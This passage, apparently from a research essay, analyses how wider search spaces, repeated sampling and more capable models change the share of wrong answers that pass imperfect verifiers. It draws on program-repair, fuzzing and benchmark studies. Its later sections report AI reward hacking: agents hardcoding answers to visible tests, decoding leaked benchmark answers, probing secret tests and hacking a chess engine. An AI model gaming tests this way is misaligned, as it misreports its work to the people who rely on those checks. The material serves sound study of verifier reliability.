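In the parts of the search spaces that the systems could explore in 12 hours, plausible patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. The exception was the php interpreter, which has by far the largest test suite. There, the factor was only in the tens.

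Prophet's results on the other programs show that two ways of widening the search space can have very different effects. Each row gives totals over all the defects, and the last column is the ratio among the patches that Prophet found.

| Space | Plausible patches found in 12 hours | Correct patches among them | Exploits per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 statements | 2,564 | 7 | 365 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 10,968 | 6 | 1,827 |
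| 2,000 statements | 1,229 | 7 | 175 |

Richer conditions more than quadrupled the number of plausible patches, while the number of correct ones fell by one. The per-defect results in Long and Rinard's longer version of the paper make the increase look less dramatic, because three defects in libtiff, an image library, supplied 10,542 of the 10,968 plausible patches. Most of the increase also consisted of variations on a few edits. Prophet uses templates, which are patches with a blank for a condition, and the number of templates that produced a plausible patch fell from 2,181 to 561. For one libtiff defect, 1,423 templates produced 1,703 plausible patches in the standard space, while 111 templates produced 4,308 with richer conditions.

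The count again depends on which patches are treated as distinct. Guards such as x < 5 and x < 6 are different patches, but they may make the program behave identically on almost every input it receives. The exploits that Prophet found became fewer when counted by template.

The variants also used up the search time, because a wrong patch that passes every test has to run through the whole suite, while one that fails can be discarded at the first failure. On the same libtiff defect, Prophet tried 70,050 templates in the standard space and only 4,679 in the space with richer conditions.

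Widening the search to 2,000 statements instead halved the number of plausible patches. The larger space still contains every exploit in the smaller one, so the number fell because Prophet ran out of time to find them. According to the per-defect results, it tried about 49% of the templates in the standard space within 12 hours, but only 6.5% of those in the wider one. The ratio of 175 therefore describes only the part of the space that Prophet explored, and the ratio in the rest is unknown.

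On php, widening Prophet's search space from 100 to 200 statements raised the number of exploits found from 264 to 267 and the number of correct patches from 15 to 18, so exploits fell from 94.6% to 93.7% of the patches found. Part of the improvement came from a defect whose smaller space held only 14 templates and no correct patch. Its wider space held 14,692 templates, and Prophet found four plausible patches there, two of them correct. The change in share is small, but it shows that finding more exploits doesn't have to mean that they make up a larger share of the patches.

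### Blocking

A repair system that stops at the first plausible patch may never reach a correct one. Long and Rinard call a correct patch blocked if it is in the search space but the system first finds an incorrect patch that passes the tests. With php included, the defects for which Prophet's search space contains a correct patch divide as follows.

| Outcome after 12 hours | Standard space | Largest space |
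|---|---|---|
| First plausible patch is correct | 15 | 6 |
| An incorrect patch blocks the correct one | 4 | 11 |
| No plausible patch found | 0 | 7 |
| Total with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 |

The largest space, with 2,000 statements and both extensions, contains correct patches for five more defects, yet Prophet returned correct patches for nine fewer. Blocking and lack of time both contributed. Long and Rinard found that neither going beyond 200 statements nor adding either extension ever increased the number of defects for which the first plausible patch was correct. Widening the narrowest space from 100 statements to 200 did help, raising that number from 12 to 15 for Prophet.

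A narrow search space can exclude correct patches, as happened with the earlier repair systems GenProg, RSRepair and AE. Long and Rinard report that these systems produced correct patches for only one or two of the 69 defects, and that most of their patches just deleted functionality. The correct patches that SPR and Prophet found for the other defects lay outside the older systems' search spaces. ClearView did well with a space aimed at the intended fixes. It recorded which conditions held while a program ran normally, and generated patches that restored a condition when an attack broke it. In a test on ten vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, it patched nine, each after at most three attempts.

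Comparing SPR with Prophet also isolates the effect of search order, because both search the same space. SPR orders candidates by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a model trained on patches written by human developers. In the standard space, the first plausible patch was correct for 11 defects with SPR and 15 with Prophet. The number of exploits was the same for both, so the difference must come from the order.

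Long and Rinard also calculated what would happen if a developer reviewed ten of the plausible patches that Prophet found for each defect. Outside php, the first ten in Prophet's order included a correct patch for five defects, compared with an expected 2.1 for ten chosen at random. A good order can thus compensate when incorrect patches far outnumber correct ones, but apparently not when the search space becomes too wide. In the largest space, Prophet lost its lead over SPR. Its first plausible patch was correct for six defects, compared with seven for SPR.

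These results cover two related systems and only 24 defects with a correct patch in any of the search spaces, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight. The mechanism seems general, however, because any system that returns the first solution to pass can return an exploit if a wider space puts one ahead of the intended solution.

### How the number of finds grows with effort

How many exploits a space contains is a separate question from how many a search will find as it tries more candidates. The best evidence on the second question comes from fuzzing, which looks for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes.

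In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time it takes to find the same bugs. For one test set, LibFuzzer would need less than a minute on 512 machines to find the vulnerabilities that a single machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, so a linear increase in bugs takes an exponential increase in machines. They obtained these figures by rescaling the times of real runs and assuming that machines share discoveries without overhead, so the actual number of machines needed would be higher.

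Their explanation starts from a simple formula. If each input has probability pᵢ of revealing bug i, the expected number of distinct bugs after n inputs is

S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Bug i is unlikely to turn up while n is much smaller than 1/pᵢ, and almost certain to have turned up once n is much larger. Doubling n therefore mainly reveals bugs in the next band of probabilities, which are about half as likely to turn up as those in the band before. If every band contains about the same number of bugs, every doubling reveals about the same number of new ones. In one of Böhme and Falk's simulations, 1,000 bugs are spread evenly over 32 such bands, so each doubling should reveal about 31 new bugs.

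This depends on the probabilities being very uneven, with a few common bugs and many rare ones. Böhme and Falk point out that the law fails if all bugs are equally likely or if there is only one bug. They infer the uneven distribution from the shape of their measured curves.

The formula also applies to exploits if a generator draws candidates independently and pᵢ is the probability that it proposes exploit i. Böhme and Falk measured bugs and code coverage, so it is an assumption that the probabilities of a specification's exploits are similarly uneven. If they are, a longer search will keep finding new exploits, but more and more slowly.

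The list of exploits can grow while their share of accepted answers stays constant, as with random draws from the 256 functions. Suppose the imagined language model, which proposes an exploit 1% of the time, is equally likely to propose each of the 80. One would expect it to produce about 9 different exploits in 1,000 attempts, about 57 in 10,000, and all 80 in 100,000. Exploits remain 1.1% of its accepted answers, but once duplicates are removed, they make up about 90% of the solutions after 1,000 attempts and 98.8% after 100,000. A report that a longer search "found many more exploits" could therefore describe a model that proposes exploits at the same rate throughout.

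How quickly a search finds its first exploit depends on how common exploits are among the candidates. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested verifiers of the kind that developers use to reward language models in training, by sending them answers from a fixed pool. With a deliberately buggy verifier, a search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics, and within four queries in all 100. With a strict verifier, it found none at any query budget. If the draws were independent, 94 successes in 100 would mean that roughly three-quarters of the answers in the pool were exploits for the buggy verifier. The search was therefore fast because exploits were common in that pool, and they could be far rarer among a model's own answers.

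The discovery curve looks different for a search that optimises a score. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) used reinforcement learning to look for unwanted ways of scoring in the ice hockey game NHL26. As a baseline, it trained 20 agents with the same reward from different random starting points. It argues that when a few strategies are clearly better than the rest, an optimal algorithm always converges on those few. Further runs would then be unlikely to find anything new, however many exploits the game contains, unless playtesters improved the computer-controlled goalie or changed the reward to ignore what they had already found.

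A better generator can change the curve itself, because it changes the probabilities pᵢ. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, the security researcher Andrey Konovalov suggested that finding new bugs faster would take a better fuzzer, not more copies of an existing one. Recent experience with language models fits this. *SoK* (2026), a review of their use in vulnerability research, found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code turned up several times more often than before. Earlier searches had presumably missed these bugs many times, so it seems unlikely that running the same tools on more machines would have exposed so many at once. But disclosure counts also rise when more people look, so they do not show how much of the increase came from better generators.

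## Repeated sampling and the share of exploits

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to try more candidates. A language model answers the same prompt N times, a verifier checks each answer, and the system submits one that the verifier accepts, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Every answer comes from the same probability distribution.

### One task

Let a be the probability that a single draw is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that the verifier accepts it at all. The difference, s − a, is the probability of drawing an exploit. Suppose the system submits the first answer that passes. The k-th draw supplies a correct submission if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 draws and the next one is correct and passes, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding these up for k = 1 to N gives

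P(correct submission) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that picks at random among all the answers the verifier accepts. The proof assigns each answer a random arrival time. Each accepted answer is then equally likely to arrive first, so taking the first one is equivalent to picking one at random.

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it rises towards 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the probability that an accepted answer is correct, and it does not depend on N. The share of exploits among submissions is therefore 1 − a/s whatever the value of N, but the expected number of exploits drawn, N(s − a), grows in proportion to N.

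Once the verifier has accepted an answer, drawing more answers cannot make the submission more reliable, but better checking sometimes can. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeated independent checks of one candidate, which strengthen the verifier, from drawing different candidates, which is only a way of searching. Repeated checks help if they make different mistakes. Iyengar measured this with eight language models acting as judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a random judge with the majority of nine calls left the average a/s at about 0.72. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change raised it from 0.57 to 0.64.

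### A set of tasks

Across a benchmark's tasks, the overall share of exploits can rise with more draws even though it is constant on each task. For example, a draw might be correct and accepted with probability 0.5 on an easy task and 0.001 on a hard one, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.01 on both. The system submits at most one answer per task.

| Draws per task | Expected correct submissions | Expected wrong submissions | Share of exploits |
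|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.020 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.115 | 10.4% |
| 100 | 1.041 | 0.628 | 37.6% |
| Unlimited | 1.071 | 0.929 | 46.4% |

In every row, exploits make up 0.01/0.51, or 2%, of submissions on the easy task and 0.01/0.011, or 91%, on the hard task. With one draw per task, nearly all submissions come from the easy task. With unlimited draws, both tasks always produce a submission, so the overall share is the average of 2% and 91%. The extra draws mostly replace "no answer" on the hard task with an exploit.

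The share rises with more draws only if we count one submission per task. If we counted every accepted draw instead, the wrong share would be 0.02/0.521, or 3.8%, for any number of draws. Two evaluators could therefore report a flat share and a rising one from the same samples.

The number of draws it took to find an accepted answer also helps predict whether the answer is wrong, but only for someone who doesn't know which task it came from. An answer accepted on the first draw is wrong 3.8% of the time. If the first acceptance comes on the tenth draw, the answer is wrong 84% of the time, because a task that takes that many draws is almost certainly the hard one. For someone who already knows the task is hard, the probability is 91% regardless of the number of draws.

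### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. They drew 200 programs per task from each model and used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier, but counted a program as correct only if it passed a much larger set of tests. In one task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also truncated each number to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the larger set.

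For each number of attempts K up to 200, the researchers submitted a passing program if the first K attempts contained one. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and submitting nothing scored 0. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the same attempts.

The share of exploits rose with K. Stroebl and colleagues call this surprising at first, since sampling is "memoryless", but attribute it to the strongly bimodal difficulty of the tasks. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the remaining tasks were more likely to yield exploits. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best K was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even without a penalty for computation.

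If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while the share of exploits among the answers it might add is below 1/(1 + c), which is 20% when c is 4. On a single task that share never changes, so the best policy is either to sample until the verifier accepts an answer or not to sample at all. There is a finite best number of attempts when the kind of task is unknown and each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. In the worked case above, with c = 4, the best number is four attempts per task.

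Stroebl and colleagues also built a model of this process, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The generator solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is therefore wrong 16% of the time. A single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so a program accepted on the second attempt is wrong 42% of the time. This rises to 58% on the third attempt and levels off at 63%, which is the share of accepted programs that are wrong on hard tasks at every attempt.

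The share of exploits rose much more gradually for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. Many of the exploits came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks they kept for analysis, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. Some programs counted as wrong only because they ran too slowly on large inputs, or because they handled an edge case differently where the task was ambiguous. Whether those are exploits depends on what the task's author wanted. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the tasks are now easy, so a best K of 5 is weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism does not depend on the model.

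### What later studies add

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?*. Qwen3-8B answered each problem up to eight times, and a program compared only the final result with a reference, so faulty reasoning could pass. Three mathematics PhDs then graded 300 accepted answers without knowing how many attempts each problem had taken.

| Attempts before the verifier first accepted an answer | Accepted answers that graders judged wrong |
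|---|---|
| 1–2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

Each row is based on 100 answers, so the standard error is about five points. The difference between the first and last rows is therefore clear, but the increase from 28% to 35% could be chance. The first row also leaves out problems on which both of the first two answers passed, so it doesn't represent the easiest problems. When two language models graded larger samples, the order was the same but the shares were lower, rising from 7% to 13% with one model and from 12% to 24% with the other. The shares depend a good deal on how strict the grader is.

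Rao and colleagues also state that, for a given problem, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong does not depend on N. But a problem that yields its first accepted answer only on the N-th attempt is probably one the model is bad at. They prove that the expected probability of a wrong answer on such problems rises with N, assuming that the verifier's false-positive rate is the same for every problem.

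When developers use accepted answers as training data, more attempts per problem bring in harder problems and a higher share of exploits. Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from two attempts per problem, and it averaged 21.7 on five mathematics benchmarks. With sixteen attempts, it had three times as many training pairs but averaged 20.7. Exploits may not be the only reason for the lower average, because rare answers also require a larger change to the model, which can make training unstable.

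The effect is more extreme when the model can't solve most of the tasks. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) replayed stored answers from Llama 3 8B to 140 programming competition problems. For 91% of the problems, none of the model's 10,000 samples was correct. Bae allowed an average of 16 attempts per problem and simulated a verifier that accepted wrong answers at a fixed rate. When the verifier accepted an answer, the attempts left for that problem went to problems that had no accepted answer yet.

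| False-positive rate | Problems solved | Problems with an accepted wrong answer | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 16.6% | 74% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 78.5% | 94% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 96% |

A problem the model can never solve has a = 0, so every accepted answer to it is an exploit. Such problems produce no submissions under a perfect verifier, but each eventually produces a wrong submission under an imperfect one.

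An imperfect verifier can look nearly perfect when few samples are drawn. Iyengar shows that, compared with a verifier that makes no false acceptances, it lowers the probability of a correct submission by at most N times its average false-positive rate, where N is the number of draws. With a rate of 0.1% and ten draws, the loss is at most one percentage point. With 1,000 draws, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the loss. In Iyengar's data on programming competition problems, the false-positive rate of the public tests was zero for most problems but high for a few. A short trial run could easily miss the tasks that will later produce most of the exploits.

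### Draws that share something

The constant share on each task depends on the samples being independent. Bae points out that separate samples from one prompt at a fixed temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) are independent by construction. They may still include many duplicates, but duplicates alone are not a problem.

Samples aren't independent when they share something that was itself chosen at random. Suppose an agent first writes a plan and then samples N programs from it. If half its plans are good and half are bad, with the same probabilities as the easy and hard tasks above, the share of exploits on this single task rises from 3.8% to 46% as N grows. If the agent wrote a new plan for each program, the share would stay at 3.8%. Iyengar's formula doesn't cover this kind of dependence, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers may bias its predictions,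 especially at large N.

### Checking during generation

The formula also assumes that the generator's distribution is fixed, but a verifier can change it without any training. Some systems check an answer as the model writes it and redraw the latest token (a word or piece of a word) whenever the check fails. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) warns that this can unintentionally change the relative probabilities of the answers that satisfy the constraints.

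Suppose, for example, that a model writes two-token answers and starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the second token completes an intended solution 10% of the time, and after B it completes an exploit 90% of the time. Otherwise the answer fails. If the system draws whole answers and the verifier checks each one, 5% of draws are intended solutions and 45% are exploits, so exploits make up 90% of the answers that pass. If the system keeps the first token and redraws only the second until the answer passes, half the accepted answers begin with A, and the share of exploits falls to 50%. The model and the satisfying set are the same in both cases. If the 10% and 90% were swapped, redrawing only the second token would raise the share from 10% to 50%.

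### Feedback between attempts

Many coding agents see why an attempt failed before they try again, so a and s may change from one attempt to the next. The share of exploits could then fall if an error message leads the agent to a bug it had missed, or rise if the message shows exactly which output to imitate.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied such a loop on 449 real issues from Python projects. One system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue's description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the project's own hidden or regression tests. For the other 220 issues, the model received the test and the error logs and could revise its patch up to 15 times. These revisions produced 22 more passing patches, 14 of which were wrong, and raised the overall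 share of exploits to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

Ahmed and colleagues revised only patches that had failed at first, so the new passes came from harder issues, where the share of wrong patches would probably have been higher even without feedback. The higher share therefore doesn't show that feedback taught the model to exploit the test. When they hid the test and told the model only whether its patch had passed, 13 of the 18 Claude patches that then passed were wrong. When they removed other hints as well, 8 of 14 were wrong. These numbers are small, but they give no clear sign that seeing the test was the main cause. A fairer comparison would draw fresh patches for the same 220 issues and check whether fewer than 14 in 22 of those that passed were wrong.

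The loop could also rewrite the test, and in 4 of the 22 cases with Claude it did, either alone or together with the code. This changed the specification during the search, but the formula assumes a fixed specification.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Stroebl and colleagues contrast unit tests with what they call oracle verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer. Their main example is a proof checker, and they list all eight papers that use one, out of the 20 they survey, under oracle verifiers. If the checker has no false positives, then a = s, the share of exploits is zero, and one can sample indefinitely.

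This holds for the statement as formalised, provided that the checker is sound, but the proof may still not establish what the author meant. If someone formalises a theorem with contradictory assumptions, every proof of it is valid and none is what the author wanted. For a theorem, the formula therefore gives a share of exploits of 0% if the statement is faithful and 100% if it isn't (a = 0), regardless of the number of draws. For verified programs, the share can fall in between if the specification is weak, as IronFleet's was.

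Over a set of theorems, the share of exploits depends on which statements the search proves first, and more sampling can lower it. Suppose 10 of 100 statements are unfaithful in a way that makes them trivial, and a draw proves each with probability 0.5. The other 90 are faithful but hard, and a draw proves each with probability 0.01. After one draw per statement, the expected number of proofs is 5 for unfaithful statements and 0.9 for faithful ones, so about 85% of the proved statements are unfaithful. With unlimited draws, the search proves all 100 and the share falls to 10%.

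The direction is the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found on HumanEval, where the tasks that models solved quickly were the ones with few exploits. Sampling longer gives more weight to the tasks on which models take longest to find an accepted answer. The overall share of exploits rises if exploits dominate on those tasks, and falls if they dominate on the tasks where models find an accepted answer right away.

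## More capable generators and the share of exploits

On a single task, drawing more samples from the same model doesn't change the share of exploits, but using a better model does. A better model gives more correct answers, which lowers the share, and makes different mistakes, which raises it. Published measurements seem to conflict partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

### Wrong answers that pass and passing answers that are wrong

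Iyengar calculated false-positive rates for 17 language models on HumanEval, again checking the original tests against the larger set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The rank correlation between a model's single-attempt accuracy and its false-positive rate was 0.97, so ranking the models by either measure gives almost the same order. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

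This is probably because a good model's mistakes are smaller. In the pair-of-bits example, one test suite checked only the inputs 01 and 10. If a generator's wrong functions each err on a single input, chosen at random, half of them pass. If it instead picks at random from all 255 wrong functions, 5.9% pass.

Stroebl and colleagues, who collected the samples that Iyengar reused, report that weaker models have higher rates of "false positives", which they define as the fraction of passing programs that are wrong. This fraction is the share of exploits. Iyengar presents the correlation of 0.97 as a replication of their finding, but the two papers measure different quantities.

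The table shows how both results can hold at once. It uses the false-positive rates of Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o, illustrative accuracies of 10% and 90%, and the assumption that the tests accept every correct program.

| Out of 1,000 programs | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong but accepted | 13.5 | 31 |
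| Share of exploits among accepted programs | 11.9% | 3.3% |

If p is the model's accuracy and f its false-positive rate, the ratio of exploits to correct programs among those accepted is

r = f × (1 − p)/p.

f is about 21 times higher for the stronger model than for the weaker one, but (1 − p)/p is 81 times lower, falling from 9 to 1/9. Higher accuracy doesn't always outweigh a higher f. If the stronger model kept its false-positive rate but solved only half the tasks, its share of exploits would be 24%, twice the weaker model's. At 90% accuracy, though, even a test suite that accepted everything would give a share of only 10%.

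The stronger model in the table gets more exploits past the tests per attempt (31 in 1,000, compared with 13.5), but exploits make up a smaller share of its accepted programs, so which model exploits the tests more depends on the measure. The number per attempt can't keep rising as models improve, because a model that is nearly always right submits few wrong programs. At 99% accuracy and the same false-positive rate, about 3 in 1,000 attempts would be exploits.

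In Stroebl and colleagues' data, the share of exploits fell roughly in a straight line as single-attempt accuracy rose, on both benchmarks and across several families of models. This limits how much resampling can help a weak model. If the weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct less often than a strong model's single attempts, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. This was true of several of the models when compared with GPT-4o.

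Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The comparison may also make the weaker models look better than they are, since it can only use tasks on which a model passed the tests at least once. Even with 1,000 attempts per task, Cohere's Command Light never passed the tests on a substantial fraction of tasks. These were presumably hard tasks, where a rare pass would often be an exploit.

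Iyengar found that the rise in false positives is easier to correct when the verifier gives a score. For 16 of 19 reward models (models trained to score answers), Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers to competition mathematics problems cleared a fixed threshold more often than the 8B version's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about as many as expected by chance. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so its error rate has to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

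### SpecBench

*SpecBench*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Weco AI, tests newer models on much larger programs than those in HumanEval. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification, a set of visible tests that the agent can run as often as it likes, and a second set of tests that the agent can't see.

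The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For example, the visible tests for a database check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may combine all three in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests. *SpecBench* reports the gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

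The researchers ran the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, as well as OpenCode with a range of other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Nearly every combination scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so more capable models had smaller gaps because they scored higher on the hidden tests. The researchers measured capability by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that is only a rough guide to programming skill. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, still had gaps of 43 to 48 points.

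The gap also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap across runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Codex and Claude Code started with fairly small gaps, but these grew as the search continued, and the worst runs often got worse. An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, found a similar trend when agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The proportion of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the proportion with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

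The earlier study also suggests that a model's tendency to exploit tests depends on the kind of task. It measured how often an agent improved the visible score without improving the real one. On the graphics tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 did this most often (84.0%) and GPT-5.1-Codex least (70.5%). On ten algorithm problems, the order reversed, with Claude at 33.3% and GPT at 55.7%, but these figures have wide margins of error.

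### Exploitation or honest failure?

A gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't show that an agent cheated. The agent may have tried to build a working database, for example, and failed at the hardest part. *SpecBench* reports that deliberate exploits were rare in the programs inspected. One exploit was a "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Far more often, an agent had written each feature separately, and the features did not work together.

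Honest failures and deliberate exploits both count as exploits here, but better models should produce fewer honest failures and not necessarily fewer deliberate exploits. If honest failures make up most of the gap, the gap could shrink even as deliberate exploits become more common.

Some of the gap may also come from the tests themselves. *SpecBench* reports results on the same tests for a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Nobody had optimised the compiler against these tests, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all its failures came from compiling invalid programs it should have rejected, because its developers had used tests that contained only valid programs. Its gap of 14.5 points therefore can't be due to optimisation against the visible tests. The median gap for agents working alone on the same task was 55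 points, so most of their gap probably has a cause other than the tests.

One experiment helps distinguish inability from lack of incentive. When the researchers expanded the visible set for one database task with tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently make the features work together once it had an incentive to. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks and grew by 25 points on the C compiler, which looks more like inability.

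The average gap also doesn't measure the share of exploits. Ten programs, each with a gap of 10 points, have the same average as nine perfect programs and one with a gap of 100. If the author needs every hidden test to pass, the share of exploits is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. *SpecBench* is therefore good evidence that stronger models write programs that meet more of the specification, but weaker evidence that fewer of their accepted programs are exploits.

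### When capability could raise the share

A better model has a higher share of exploits among the solutions the verifier accepts if its accepted exploits increase by a larger factor than its correct answers. Suppose a weaker model solves 30% of its tasks and gets an exploit accepted on 1%, while a stronger one solves 60% and gets an exploit accepted on 4%. The share rises from 3.2% to 6.3%, even though the stronger model solves twice as many tasks.

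The share of exploits could rise if a model becomes better at working out how the checker operates than at doing the task. Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark, then looked for the encrypted answers online and tried to decode them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. A much weaker model could hardly have done either.

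Such exploits also undermine the measurement. A model that obtains the hidden tests can pass them as well as the visible ones, so its gap on a benchmark like *SpecBench* would be zero. Someone would have to read the record of what the model did to detect the exploit.

Training can also shift a model's attention towards the checker. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the preferences of users and developers conflicted with what the grading program rewarded. OpenAI's o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed. Training can thus change what a model aims at as well as what it can do, and it is hard to separate the two by comparing successive models.

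People also tend to give better models harder work, which can raise the overall share of exploits even if the new model is better on every kind of task. Suppose that exploits make up 5% of the weaker model's accepted programs on short projects and 40% on long ones, and that the stronger model's rates are 2% and 20%. If people used the weaker model only for short projects, and half of the stronger model's accepted programs come from long ones, the share that users see rises from 5% to 11%.

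The trend with program size in *SpecBench* makes this plausible, as do the game experiments in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), where most models cheated more as the puzzles became harder. But harder tasks can also be harder to cheat on. *Countdown-Code* measured cheating as a share of the programs that passed the visible tests. Every model had a lower rate on LeetCode's algorithm problems than on HumanEval, and the highest rate on LeetCode was 14%.

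### Cheating rates in newer models

Most recent reports give the percentage of runs in which a model cheats or tries to. We can't calculate the share of exploits from this figure unless we also know how often the model succeeds honestly. If two models each get an exploit accepted in 10% of runs, but one solves 80% of tasks honestly and the other solves 5%, exploits make up 11% of the first model's accepted solutions and 67% of the second's.

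*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A Chinese account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives each model's cheating rate. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) and *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) describe results from 25 scenarios that the security company Gray Swan published in December. Rogero also summarises a report by the code editor company Cursor on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software issues.

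| Test | Source | What the percentage counts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess against Stockfish | Ward | Runs with hacking or an attempt at it, out of all runs | o1-preview 36%, o3 88% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 茄子 | Runs with an attempt to cheat, out of all runs | GPT-5.4 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, Claude Mythos Preview 7.8% |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | InternetUA | Tests in which the model cheated, out of all tests | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% each, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
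| SWE-bench Pro | Rogero | Successes that retrieved a known solution, out of all successes | Claude Opus 4.8 Max 63% |

Only the last row gives the share of exploits among accepted solutions. That share comes from another model's judgement of 731 runs, and it depends on what the author wanted. Someone who just needs the bug fixed may be glad that the agent found an existing fix, but a benchmark's author wants to know whether the agent can write one.

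In the chess experiments, o3 hacked far more often than the earlier model, but it never won a game fairly, so all its wins were exploits. When no honest solution is within reach, a more capable model may find more exploits, but they still make up 100% of its solutions.

AISI's results show no clear trend with capability. GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than its two successors, but each model had only about 475 runs, too few to rank the three reliably. AISI attributes cheating largely to how developers train their models, including alignment training, and not just to capability. Gray Swan's results fit this view, since they differ by developer in a way that is hard to explain by capability alone. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were more than ten times those of the two Claude models.

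Rogero concludes that the evidence on capability is mixed. Cursor found that more capable models generally exploited tests more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which uses coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, found the same pattern, except with Claude. *SpecBench* suggests the opposite. These studies may all be right, since they count different things.

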